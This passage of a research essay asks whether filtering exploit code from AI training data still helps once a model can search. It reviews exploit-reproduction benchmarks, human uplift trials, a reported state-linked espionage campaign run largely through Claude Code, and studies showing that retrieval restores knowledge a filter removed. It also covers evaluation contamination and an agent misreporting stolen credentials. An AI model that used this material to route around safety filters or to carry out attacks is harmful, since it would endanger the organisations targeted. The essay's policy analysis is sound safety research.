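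Attackers also return to old flaws for years. Of the 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its exploited list in the first half of 2026, 148 were more than a year old when the first evidence of exploitation appeared, and 55 were more than four years old. That count leaves out flaws already known to be under attack, which are far more numerous. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* found attempts to exploit almost 8,000 CVEs in December 2022 alone, about two thirds of the 12,243 that its sensors had seen attacked over the preceding six and a half years.

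Old exploits keep working because many organisations patch slowly. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* cites a finding that companies fix about 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities in a month. Cyentia found that organisations needed about 22 days to fix half the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products and about 900 days for Linux and SAP. A pretraining filter would most directly affect attacks on these old flaws, because the exploits were public well before a new model's knowledge cutoff.

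### What "freely available" amounts to

For *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), Dang, Li and colleagues spent more than 600 hours gathering 470,921 proof-of-concept (PoC) reports from 13 sources, including Exploit-DB, Metasploit, GitHub and several bug trackers. They found no PoC in the collection for 78.9% of 234,982 CVEs. The true share is probably somewhat lower, since only 18.5% of the reports gave a CVE number and some of the others must describe flaws that have one. The 21.1% with a PoC is still five times the figure from Householder and colleagues, who used two exploit repositories and stopped counting after a year.

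A published PoC may not be usable. Only 58% of the reports gave the steps for triggering the flaw, and under 1% explained how to tell whether the attempt had worked. Dang and colleagues then gave 150 CVEs, chosen at random from those with a PoC, to researchers with over three years' security experience. The researchers reproduced 42 by following the reports alone, and another 76 after combining reports, filling in missing details and debugging code. They could not reproduce the remaining 32. Each flaw took an average of three hours of work when the PoC was code and 5.5 hours when it was a set of manual instructions, not counting the time needed to set up the vulnerable software.

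An attacker might find this easier or harder than the researchers did. In 22 of the 32 failures, the researchers could not set up a working test environment, often because the vulnerable version was no longer available. An attacker whose target already runs that version does not need to install it, though practising on a live target risks discovery. An attacker's task could be harder because the researchers controlled the machines they attacked, nobody was defending those machines, and triggering a flaw may only cause a crash. The experiment also does not cleanly measure work without AI, because the researchers used ChatGPT in 49 of the 76 rescues. They solved the other 27 by piecing together several public reports, so they succeeded on 69 of the 150 without a model's help. It is unknown how many of the 49 they could have solved by hand.

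Many files that look like exploits are useless. VulnCheck's staff read the exploit repositories that appear on GitHub each day and record which are genuine. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that they accepted about 45% in the first seven and a half months of 2026, down from around 51% in the previous couple of years. The most common reason for rejection was that a repository contained no exploit, only a summary, a placeholder or a script that checks for the flaw. The second most common was fake AI-written code that looks plausible at a glance but does nothing. The acceptance rate slightly understates what an attacker could use, because the staff also reject copies of other people's work. GitHub also supplies only 14–20% of the exploit code that VulnCheck tracks.

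A small share of the repositories contain code that attacks whoever runs it. In one case, somebody took VulnCheck's scanner for a flaw in Juniper equipment, added a hidden command that downloaded malware, and reposted it. *How security professionals are being attacked* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2022) warns that code-sharing sites don't guarantee that a PoC comes from a trustworthy source or does what it should. Ready-made code would make the greatest difference to beginners who can't read it, but they are also easy victims because they can't check it first, as a professional can.

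Somebody who searches for an exploit for a well-known flaw will usually find plenty of candidates, but still has to work out which to trust. In a Leiden University thesis, The (2026) analysed more than 93,000 GitHub repositories that referred to 6,531 CVEs, an average of about 14 per CVE.

Metasploit modules spare their users most of this work, but at the end of 2022 they covered only 1,905 CVEs, or 1% of the catalogue, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. Attackers tried 60.5% of those flaws in December 2022, compared with about 4% of all CVEs. Packaging can't explain the whole difference, because contributors write modules for flaws worth attacking. About 85% of the flaws under attack that month had no module, so the attackers were using other public code, private tools or their own work.

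### The dispute over publishing attack code

People who publish exploits argue that secrecy protects nobody for long. Mitra and Ransbotham give most of the reasons in their LSE article. No clear line separates people who should know about a flaw from people who should not, information leaks once anyone has it, and some attackers may have found the flaw already. A software company may also be slow to fix the flaw without public pressure. Exploit publishers add that a working exploit proves to a doubtful vendor or customer that the danger is real.

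Defenders also use public exploits. Dang and colleagues list several purposes, such as checking whether a scanner's warning is genuine and whether a patch has worked. Exploits also help defenders decide what to patch. In the December 2022 data, a company that fixed every flaw that had a Metasploit module would have covered 14.9% of the flaws under attack, against 5.9% for a company that followed CISA's list, and a larger share of its effort would have gone to flaws that attackers were using. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes Encore, a program that converts a public PoC into rules for finding the same attack in a company's logs. The PoC is typically available weeks before anyone has written such a rule by hand. Encore's rules detected exploits for 43 of the 45 CVEs tested, but they could do so without false alarms on legitimate traffic for only 12.

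Cyentia's findings undermine the publishers' claim that releasing an exploit before the patch speeds up the defence. They are much weaker evidence against releasing it afterwards. Cyentia recommends leaving more time between the patch and the exploit, and praises Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, for waiting an extra 30 days before publishing full details. That compromise keeps the benefits for defenders and gives slower organisations more time to install the patch.

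In a 2004 paper on when disclosure helps security, the legal scholar Peter Swire weighs how much a disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Hiding a defence works best against a first attack. On computer networks, attackers can try many times, learn from each failure and share what they learn, so secrecy quickly becomes less effective. Swire expects another disclosure of information that is already public to have little effect on attackers or defenders.

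Much of the case against filtering public exploits depends on that last point, and the evidence on PoCs weakens it. Swire's category fits a Metasploit module well, but not cases where the only public code is an incomplete report that takes an expert several hours to repair, or one genuine repository among a dozen fakes. In those cases, an explanation or a repaired copy would still really help an attacker.

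In a 2020 paper on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can apply it, and whether defenders can use it to build an effective response. Software defenders often can, because a vendor can usually fix a flaw and send the fix to everyone, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that the same is true in other fields. For N-days, though, the vendor has usually released the fix already, so another copy of the exploit protects organisations that have not installed the fix only if it prompts them to install it sooner.

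The difficulty of using public exploits therefore offers some protection, mainly against people who could not write an exploit themselves. A tool that could pick out the genuine repository, supply the missing steps and adapt the code to a particular target would help some of those people succeed where they now give up. Others would attack sooner, while more systems were still vulnerable, or try more targets in the same time. Groups that find their own zero-days would gain little. Attackers who scan the internet for machines with old flaws could gain much more, but many already have working exploits for some of those flaws.

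## What does a model add for someone who can already search?

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that a language model could exploit known software flaws without human help. A security researcher replied that the model had probably looked up the attacks. Models have improved greatly since then, but the dispute is still a useful introduction to the question because neither side made the comparison that would have answered the other.

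### The dispute of 2024

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4. An agent is a program that lets a language model use tools and choose its next action based on the results. This one took 91 lines of code and had a web browser, a command line, a code interpreter and web search. The team set up 15 known vulnerabilities on isolated machines, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. Most were in websites. The agent received a description of each vulnerability and had five attempts to exploit it.

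GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once, the 87% that people usually quote. A single try succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none. When the team withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one flaw, or 7%.

Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder for GPT-4 than exploiting it. But without descriptions of the flaws, GPT-4 still identified five correctly and exploited only one of them. If finding the flaws had been the only obstacle, it should have exploited most of those five. The descriptions must have also helped in some other way, and one obvious possibility is that they gave GPT-4 a name to search for online.

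Chris Rohlf's *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 had acted as an "intelligent scanner and crawler" that joined existing pieces of code. The agent had web search, and Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws. The US government's National Vulnerability Database linked to all of them, and its page was often the first result on Google. Most of the exploits were only a few lines long. A true test would supply the description without search. When Rohlf tried this on one flaw, GPT-4 failed because the description lacked a technical detail that the public exploits contained.

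Rohlf showed that the agent could have copied most of its attacks, but did not show that it had. Fang and colleagues had not published their prompt, which OpenAI asked them to withhold, or a record of what the agent did. Copying may not explain every success. Rohlf reported no public exploit for four of the 15 flaws, yet the agent failed on only two, so it must have exploited at least two of those four. Perhaps it found exploits that Rohlf missed, or worked from a detailed advisory. Rohlf's own test covered only one flaw, and GPT-4 apparently could not test an attack and try again if it failed, as an agent could.

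Running the same agent with the descriptions but without search would have helped a lot to answer this question. The fall from 87% to 7% happened when the agent lost the descriptions, so it doesn't show how the agent would have done without search.

Nobody ran a second comparison that matters more for uplift, in which a person gets the same descriptions and a search engine but no model. Fang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with two free tools, ZAP and Metasploit, which scored zero, but they could not run these tools on several of the flaws. Rohlf had already complained about weak baselines in February, in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, a reply to an earlier paper from the same group. That paper did not compare GPT-4 with tools such as sqlmap, which automates attacks on website databases, even though such tools had long done much of what GPT-4 did there.

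The choice of flaws also favoured the agent. Fang and colleagues kept only flaws they could reproduce themselves, which tend to be well documented. When Dang and colleagues chose flaws at random, the public reports alone were usually not enough to reproduce them.

Rohlf's objection doesn't much reduce the danger, because an attacker doesn't care whether an exploit is original. Somebody who could not have assembled the pieces now has a program that can. But the objection does count against filtering. If GPT-4 succeeded by reading exploits on the web, deleting them from its training data would have changed little.

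The disclosure dates support the same conclusion. Eleven of the 15 flaws (a different count from Rohlf's 11) became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff in November 2023. The agent exploited nine of these and all four of the older ones. A pretraining filter could not have removed exploits for flaws not yet disclosed, so filtering out specific exploits could have affected at most four of the 13 successes. A broader filter that also removed general lessons about attacking websites might have affected more.

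*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still cites the 87% figure as evidence of autonomous exploitation, without mentioning the web search or the five tries. It also describes the two free scanners as commercial.

### What search leaves to the user

Rohlf warned against confusing what AI can do with what only AI can do. This distinction is easier to apply when a model's help is split into parts, because search provides some of them well and others hardly at all.

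| Kind of help | What search alone supplies | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right exploit | Plenty of candidates for well-known flaws, many of them empty or fake | Pick out a genuine one |
| Explaining it | Whatever somebody has written about the flaw | Understand it, with nobody to ask |
| Repairing and adapting it | Sometimes a corrected copy or a Metasploit module | Most of the debugging |
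| Chaining steps | Tutorials and general methods | Choose each next step on a particular network |
| Working at scale | Free scanners and scripts | Read the results and deal with every exception |

Finding exploits is the task where search comes closest to replacing a model. For the 11 flaws in Rohlf's count, search was nearly as good as a model because working code was one click away from an official database. Search is less useful when most of the repositories that mention a flaw contain no real exploit.

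One of the agent's two failures shows the value of explanation. The detailed description of that flaw was in Chinese, which Fang and colleagues thought had confused the agent. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 the same advisory directly, it explained in detail what the text meant and how the code worked. A search engine would have led an English speaker to the same page without explaining it, so the model could have helped a person even where the agent failed.

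Models seem to add most to a public exploit by repairing it. In Dang's study, ChatGPT helped with most of the incomplete PoCs that the researchers managed to repair. In a more recent OpenAI example involving a React flaw, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted security professionals, used existing PoCs to build a program that could work through a list of targets. OpenAI shows it compromising a test service, while the more restricted model offered only defensive checks. The model started from public material, but a user with only a search engine would have had to write the program themselves.

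Newer models depend less on having an existing exploit to repair. According to Anthropic, scarce expertise long limited exploit writing more than any other step, and Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox security patches.

Chaining attack steps is the hardest part to look up, since no web page describes the network an attacker has just entered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that the model succeeded in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and the exercise assumed that the attacker was already inside.

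Scale depends mostly on cost. Fang and colleagues estimate that a successful exploit costs $8.80 with a model, compared with $25 for an expert who takes half an hour. The half hour is an assumption, and the researchers in Dang's study took much longer. Arun Koshy (2024), responding on a security mailing list to Rohlf's article, wrote that what matters is how fast attackers exploit vulnerabilities compared with how fast defenders patch them, and expected the defenders to lose. On that view, a model that only fetches and runs public code could still do a great deal of harm by running it before organisations have patched.

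### Tests with less to copy

Later experiments used more flaws and reported lower scores, at least at first. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 critical flaws in free web applications, each of which took the researchers between 5 and 24 hours to set up and exploit. They then ran three kinds of agent built on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with and without the official description of the flaw. One kind was a team of agents, which Fang's group had by then reported could attack flaws nobody had described to them.

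Given five tries, the best agent succeeded on 13% of the flaws without the description and 25% with it. (The paper's introduction instead gives 13% as the figure with the description.) This gap is far smaller than the one between 7% and 87%, partly because an agent without a description could score by finding a different, easier flaw in the same application. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether the agents could search the web, so *CVE-Bench* shows the value of a short description but does not answer Rohlf's question.

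The experiment does support Rohlf's point about older tools. The team of agents owed many of its successes to sqlmap. In one case, sqlmap found a weakness, but the agents set the tool aside and wrote 12 attacks of their own. All 12 failed, and the agents succeeded only when they went back to sqlmap. Some of what looks like a model's skill may therefore come from a free program that anyone can run. The experiment doesn't show how much, because nobody tried sqlmap without a model.

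Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, gave agents the source code and CVE description for 80 web vulnerabilities. For each one, the agents had to build a running copy of the application, locate the flaw and write a proof-of-concept exploit that triggered it. The best combination, the agent OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, completed 22.5% of the tasks within three tries.

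An attacker can skip the first of those steps because the victim has already installed the software, but the agents often failed at later steps too. Liu and colleagues also tested the stages separately. Even when they told OpenHands exactly where the flaw was, only 21.3% of its PoCs triggered it, though 70% ran without errors. Success rates ranged from 63% for a flaw common in JavaScript libraries to zero for database attacks. The agents had no browser, which made logging in difficult, and their performance fell by more than a third when they had incomplete login information. In mid-2025, agents could usually produce code that ran but could seldom make it work against a complicated application, and a beginner with a downloaded exploit has much the same trouble.

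Later models surpassed those limits. OpenAI adopted *CVE-Bench* to test its own models and made it harder by withholding the description and the source code and scoring single tries. Wizwand's *Cybersecurity vulnerability remediation on CVE-Bench 1.0*, a page that tracks scores, lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 90% in February 2026. By September, OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark because its models had little room left to improve on it.

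Some of that rise could be memory. The flaws date from 2024, and Zhu and colleagues published the benchmark's data and code, so later models may have trained on the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a clear instance from another test, ExploitBench, a set of 41 disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra received the source code, a short description and the patch, but no PoC, and scored 100%. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different CVE, from 2024, and used that to take control. Knowledge in the weights replaced a public exploit here, which is the kind of help a pretraining filter is meant to remove.

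To reduce the effect of memory, OpenAI assembled 20 V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on these and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%. The difference between 100% and 39% does not measure what memory contributed, because the newer flaws may be harder and the scoring may differ. But OpenAI reports that Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test, and it cannot have copied exploits for flaws that even the maintainers did not know about. Rohlf's description of GPT-4 as a crawler may well have been right in 2024, but it does not fit Astra.

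Irregular, an outside security company, also found a large jump when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On long scenarios that require many steps, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from Sol's 27%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty class.

### Trials with people

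An agent's score shows what a model can do alone. Measuring uplift takes a randomised trial of people with and without the model.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run for the research organisation RAND at the request of the UK's AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of differing skill attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks covering the attack from start to finish. Half had AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI.

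The differences in completion rates for whole attacks with and without AI were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technically trained people. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this too could be chance. AI helped most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the models gave beginners enough basic knowledge or motivation to get started.

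This does not prove that the models added nothing. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks with or without AI, so those attacks could reveal little difference between the groups. Half of the people with AI also met refusals, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times, so an attacker with a model that never refused might have gained more. But if the control group lacked web search as well as AI, the 18-point difference overstates what the models added to search.

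The result was quickly out of date. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, with the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, and the whole set cost under $20. The people in the trial had been allowed eight hours. The researchers included no real security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

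Researchers operated the agent and there was no control group, so this was not a second trial. Still, if novices almost never complete an attack with a 2025 chatbot, and an agent completes it from a plain request, the uplift for a novice who can install the agent must be large. On public exploits, Sperisen and colleagues write that unskilled attackers used to need malicious code prepared by someone more skilled, and that an agent can now write it on demand. They think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon. They also caution that the challenges had no defenders trying to detect and stop the attack, and that defenders also benefit from AI.

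In April, Irregular had similarly judged that GPT-5.5 gave "significant uplift" to novices and moderately skilled attackers in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's system card. This was an expert opinion based on the model's test scores, and Irregular added that the model was still weak at some things real attackers need, such as avoiding detection.

The uplift has evidently grown a lot, but none of these studies shows how much of it depends on exploits in the training data. An agent that writes its own code in response to a plain request may depend little on those exploits.

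### What attackers have used models for

In February 2024, OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts belonging to state-backed hackers and said that GPT-4 gave attackers only limited help beyond what public tools without AI could already do. This was close to Rohlf's position and was fair on the evidence available then. Two years later, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level, though Fortune (2026) reports that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate an attack. In September 2026, OpenAI put Astra in the highest category, "critical".

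These ratings describe what a model could do. The best-known account of what attackers have actually done with one came from Anthropic in November 2025. Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude carried out most of the operation, from examining networks to sorting stolen data, while people made a handful of decisions. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. Outsiders cannot check most of Anthropic's account.

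The attackers relied mainly on open-source security tools that anybody could have found with a search engine. Claude ran the tools, interpreted the results and chose the next step, against many targets at once. Public tools were therefore enough for a serious espionage campaign, with Claude doing most of the work of operating them. A pretraining filter might have made Claude worse at using the tools, but the attackers already had them and had connected them to Claude.

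## Does search at the time of use restore what a filter removed?

Connecting a model to outside material is also the simplest way around a filter. The closest thing to a direct test of whether reading that material makes up for the missing training comes from biology.

### An exam with the book open

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AISI and Oxford University trained several language models from scratch. They posted the study in 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training data, so any gap in their knowledge came from the filter.

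The filter's first stage was a list of about 6,000 suspect terms, and it flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The team used the second stage, the classifier, for only one model, and only on its last 50 billion training tokens, when developers typically feed in better and more specialised text. Everywhere else they deleted every flagged document, which removed between 8% and 10% of documents. This was crude, since the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents in the one phase where it was used.

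To test how a filtered model performs when it can look things up, the team took 1,000 abstracts from biology papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from them. Each question was meant to have a single answer that an expert would know unaided and a non-expert would struggle to guess, but that anyone could pick out after reading the abstract. The models answered the questions both "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

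The filtered model did little better than chance without the abstract, but nearly matched the unfiltered model when given it. EleutherAI calls this a negative result in its own account of *Deep Ignorance*, and suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because the best answers draw on both the supplied text and prior knowledge. Search similarly narrowed the gap between the two models in the invented example used earlier to explain marginal value.

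The exam's result was almost certain, though, because the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The open-book half mostly measures whether a filtered model can still understand a paragraph of biology. That was worth checking, since a model that had rarely seen the vocabulary might have failed. But public exploits are seldom trivial, even with the report available. The experienced researchers in Dang's study usually failed when they only followed the public reports.

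The team also gave each model exactly the right page. EleutherAI compares this to search with perfect retrieval, in which nothing is noisy, misleading or contradictory. Someone searching for an exploit finds many repositories, more than half of which may contain nothing genuine. But an agent can check whether a downloaded exploit works by running it against a test machine. A model answering a biology question has no such check, so bad search results may hinder a model less in hacking than in biology.

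The models were also small, weaker than other open models of their size, and never trained to follow instructions or work as agents. Larger models generally make better use of what they read, so I expect search to restore more in a leading model than it did here, at least for facts. Unlike recalling facts, writing an exploit takes many steps and a lot of debugging, so a multiple-choice exam can't show how well a filtered model would do it.

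The researchers found one partial remedy, circuit breaking, which is extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing when a forbidden topic comes up. Filtered models with this training resisted answering even when given the abstract, but the remedy failed when the team fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstract. Circuit breaking would also be an awkward remedy for exploits, because a model that cannot make sense of an exploit cannot help anybody defend against it.

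### Rebuilding a missing idea from its parts

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, predicted this result the year before. It discusses unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model that already has it. Perfect unlearning would leave a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen the material. A perfect pretraining filter also produces a model that has never seen the material, so whatever defeats perfect unlearning also defeats a perfect filter.

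In their example, a developer wants a model to know nothing about tigers. The model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes the model's knowledge of tigers but has to leave "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then explain in one sentence that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

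Shumailov and colleagues put the claim in symbols. Let *M* be the original model, *M̂* the model after removal, and *X̂* the questions about the removed subject. Then

*M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)*

In words, the cleaned model gives about the same answers as the original, provided the prompt contains the right explanation.

Exploits have a similar structure. An attack on a web server combines facts about how browsers send requests, how a program reads them and how a programming language handles errors. A coding assistant needs all of these facts for legitimate work. A filter that removes only the attack leaves them in the training data, and the public exploit shows how to combine them. Ben-Moshe's broader proposal would remove some of these facts too, because it also filters out material on whole classes of flaw and the techniques for exploiting them. A model filtered this way would have to read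 much more before it could use an exploit, although tutorials on those subjects are also online.

The paper makes an argument but reports no experiments, and it acknowledges that models cannot perfectly solve every task from a description. One sentence is enough to define a tiger, but it is much less clear that a few pages could make up for a model never having seen anyone take control of a program's memory. The equation is most convincing where the missing knowledge can be stated briefly and the model is otherwise strong.

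Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also screen a model's inputs and outputs. They expect this screening to have limits too, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context.

### Could the user have searched instead?

*Deep Ignorance* replies in a footnote that if a model can use a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model is likely to offer limited uplift. The filter's failure would then matter less than it seems, because the attacker would gain little from the model's success.

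Search restores what a filter removed when the attacker lacks a plain fact. OpenAI reports that its o3 model, with browsing, correctly answered 95.4% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, more than it did without browsing. A patient person with a search engine could find most of those answers too. Likewise, an attacker who only wants to know which versions of a product are vulnerable, or whether Metasploit has a module for it, can look that up and barely needs a model.

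Search does not restore what a filter removed when the attacker has the information but lacks the skill to use it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, describe a test at Anthropic that separates skill from information. They chose 21 flaws in the core of Windows that became public after the knowledge cutoff of every model they tested. Each model received what an attacker would have on the day of the patch: the program before and after the fix, a comparison of the two, and Microsoft's short advisory. The models had no network access. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws and turned 8 of them into exploits that took full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

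Everything those models read was public, or anyone could have produced it with standard tools. Yet Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 disclosed flaws took people a month or more to exploit. Attackers could have downloaded the patches on the first day, so a lack of information cannot have delayed them. A search engine is therefore a poor substitute for the model in this case, and the footnote's argument fails.

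Searching harder would also do little for an expert who needs a month to write an exploit, or for a gang that can attack only one company at a time by hand, because they lack time or scale. Xiao and colleagues say that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon with no specialised expertise. That is plausible, but their test included no novices, and experts built the setup in which the models worked.

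The same experiment shows that having the text in the prompt is not enough by itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was given the same material and triggered 15 of the flaws, but it completed no exploit. The two models differed in their ability to use the material, and search does not obviously supply that ability.

The footnote supports filtering less than it first appears to. If the attacker lacks information, a model with search adds little to search alone, so there is little harm for a filter to prevent. If the attacker lacks skill or time, the model may add a lot, but when search is available, the filter prevents harm only by removing some ability that the model can't regain by reading public pages.

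### Tests with and without a connection

The natural way to measure how much of a filter's effect remains when an agent can search would be to test filtered and unfiltered versions of the same agent, each with and without search, on the same set of flaws. Cyber evaluations tend to either allow internet access or block it, without comparing the two, and few of them involve a filtered model.

Anthropic runs most of its cyber evaluations without internet access and tells the model so in the instructions. This is sensible for safety and for measuring what a model can do unaided. But comparing filtered and unfiltered models this way would overstate how much the filter hinders attackers who are online.

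OpenAI had the opposite problem in February 2025 with deep research, a model built to browse the web at length. Its hacking tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden string. Sometimes the model found a published solution and copied the string from it. Other cases were harder to judge. The model might come across part of a solution or the challenge's source code by accident, or search for a solution and find one to a different challenge.

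OpenAI treated the copied answers as contamination because it wanted to know what the model could work out for itself. An attacker wouldn't care whether the model copied an answer or worked it out, so the contaminated score is arguably a better measure of real risk, provided that the target's weaknesses are as well documented as an old contest. Even counting the contaminated attempts, OpenAI judged that none of the models it tested reached its threshold for high risk. In early 2025, then, access to the public web was not enough to make up for the models' lack of skill.

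Tests of defensive work have a similar weakness. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) surveys tests in which agents repair vulnerable code and finds that none of them cuts off internet access at the network level. Some restrict the agent's tools instead, and others leave any restriction to whoever runs the test. When a test uses past flaws in real software, a web search leads directly to the official fix. An agent with a high score may therefore have found an existing fix instead of repairing the code itself. Rohlf raised the same doubt about GPT-4's exploits in 2024.

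Research on biological risk again comes a little closer to the missing comparison. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it. The company trained the model to browse because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially improved scores on biological-risk tests.

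OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not had the same reduction, after training both to stop refusing. gpt-oss scored about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The comparison is rough because the models differed in other ways, but it suggests that a developer can remove a lot of text and still leave most of the knowledge, in which case search has little to restore.

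### What a search may not bring back

A filtered model with a search tool could still perform worse than an unfiltered one. It might fail to identify what to search for, lack training in a technique, work more slowly, or have no network connection.

Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's report on testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulation of the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. The model worked from a command line on Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with standard attack tools. It recognised a publicised CVE and wrote an exploit for it "without needing to look it up or iterate on it", then extracted all of the simulated personal data.

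According to Anthropic's companion page, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed only a network scan to recognise a sample application that comes with Struts, a toolkit for building websites in Java. From that, it recalled the number of the flaw that the real attackers had used. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, never found the target machines. But Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only two of five attempts, and on five of the nine simulated networks it could not make meaningful progress without a specialised toolkit.

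A pretraining filter is supposed to remove this kind of recall. A filtered model might well have been stuck without internet access, but with it the model would probably have lost very little. It would still have recognised the name Struts from ordinary programming documentation, and a search for known flaws in Struts would quickly have turned up one of the most famous vulnerabilities of the past decade.

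Memory should be more useful when a flaw is obscure, because a model has to identify a possible kind of weakness before it can search for it. But few pages describe obscure flaws, so a model has little chance to memorise them even without a filter. The exploits a model has memorised best tend to be the easiest to find. Filtering may still help with flaws that have enough coverage for a model to learn something about them but too little for a hurried search to find, though I know of no measurement of how many there are.

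Recall is also less reliable than the Equifax example suggests. In one set of trials in *APT-Agent* (2026), an agent called Metasploit modules 53 times, and 16 of those calls named modules that do not exist. A correction step fixed 10 of the 16. The agent succeeded in 59 of 70 attempts with this step and in 50 of 70 without it. Even an unfiltered model therefore does better when the module names it recalls are checked, and a filtered model that looked up the names instead might do nearly as well.

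Practice with a technique is harder to replace by reading. A person with a good lock-picking manual can still be unable to open a door, and a model that first reads about memory corruption in the middle of an attack may have a similar problem. The Windows experiment suggests this, since Opus 4.8 had all the documents and could not complete the job. But the experiment doesn't show whether a filter would cause the same weakness, because neither model had exploits filtered from its training data.

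Ready-made tools can replace some of that practice. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built a toolkit called Incalmo, which turns a model's general plan of attack into the specific commands to carry it out. With Incalmo, models fully compromised 5 of 10 test networks and partly compromised 4 more. Without it, they failed almost completely. Sonnet 3.5, which gave up on the Equifax network when it had only a command line, finished the same simulation with the toolkit. Its plans had been good enough, but it lacked the technical knowledge to act on them. A public exploit framework could do the same for a filtered model, which would need information about which module to run but not about how the module works.

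Better tools help with some hacking tasks but not others. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) added better tools to an agent built on GPT-5.2, and its score on a set of web-hacking challenges rose from 54 to 68. On GOAD, a practice network where the agent has to move from one machine to another, it captured only two machines with or without the added tools. It captured a third machine after the researchers improved its planning. An agent can't search for or download a plan for a network that nobody has described. But a filter on exploit code probably wouldn't remove the ability to plan, since a model can learn that from many other kinds of text.

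Speed seems the weakest of the four. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview took just under an hour to produce its first working Firefox exploit, and a few searches would have added minutes. Delay might matter more when a defender is actively watching or when an agent is checking thousands of machines for many different flaws, but even then the agent needs to look up each exploit only once.

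The case for the filter is clearest when a model works offline, because it can then use only what is in its weights and on the machine. But an attacker can easily prepare for this by copying Exploit-DB and Metasploit before disconnecting. The filter would mainly hinder someone who hadn't planned to be offline, or a model trying to attack from inside an isolated system without those files.

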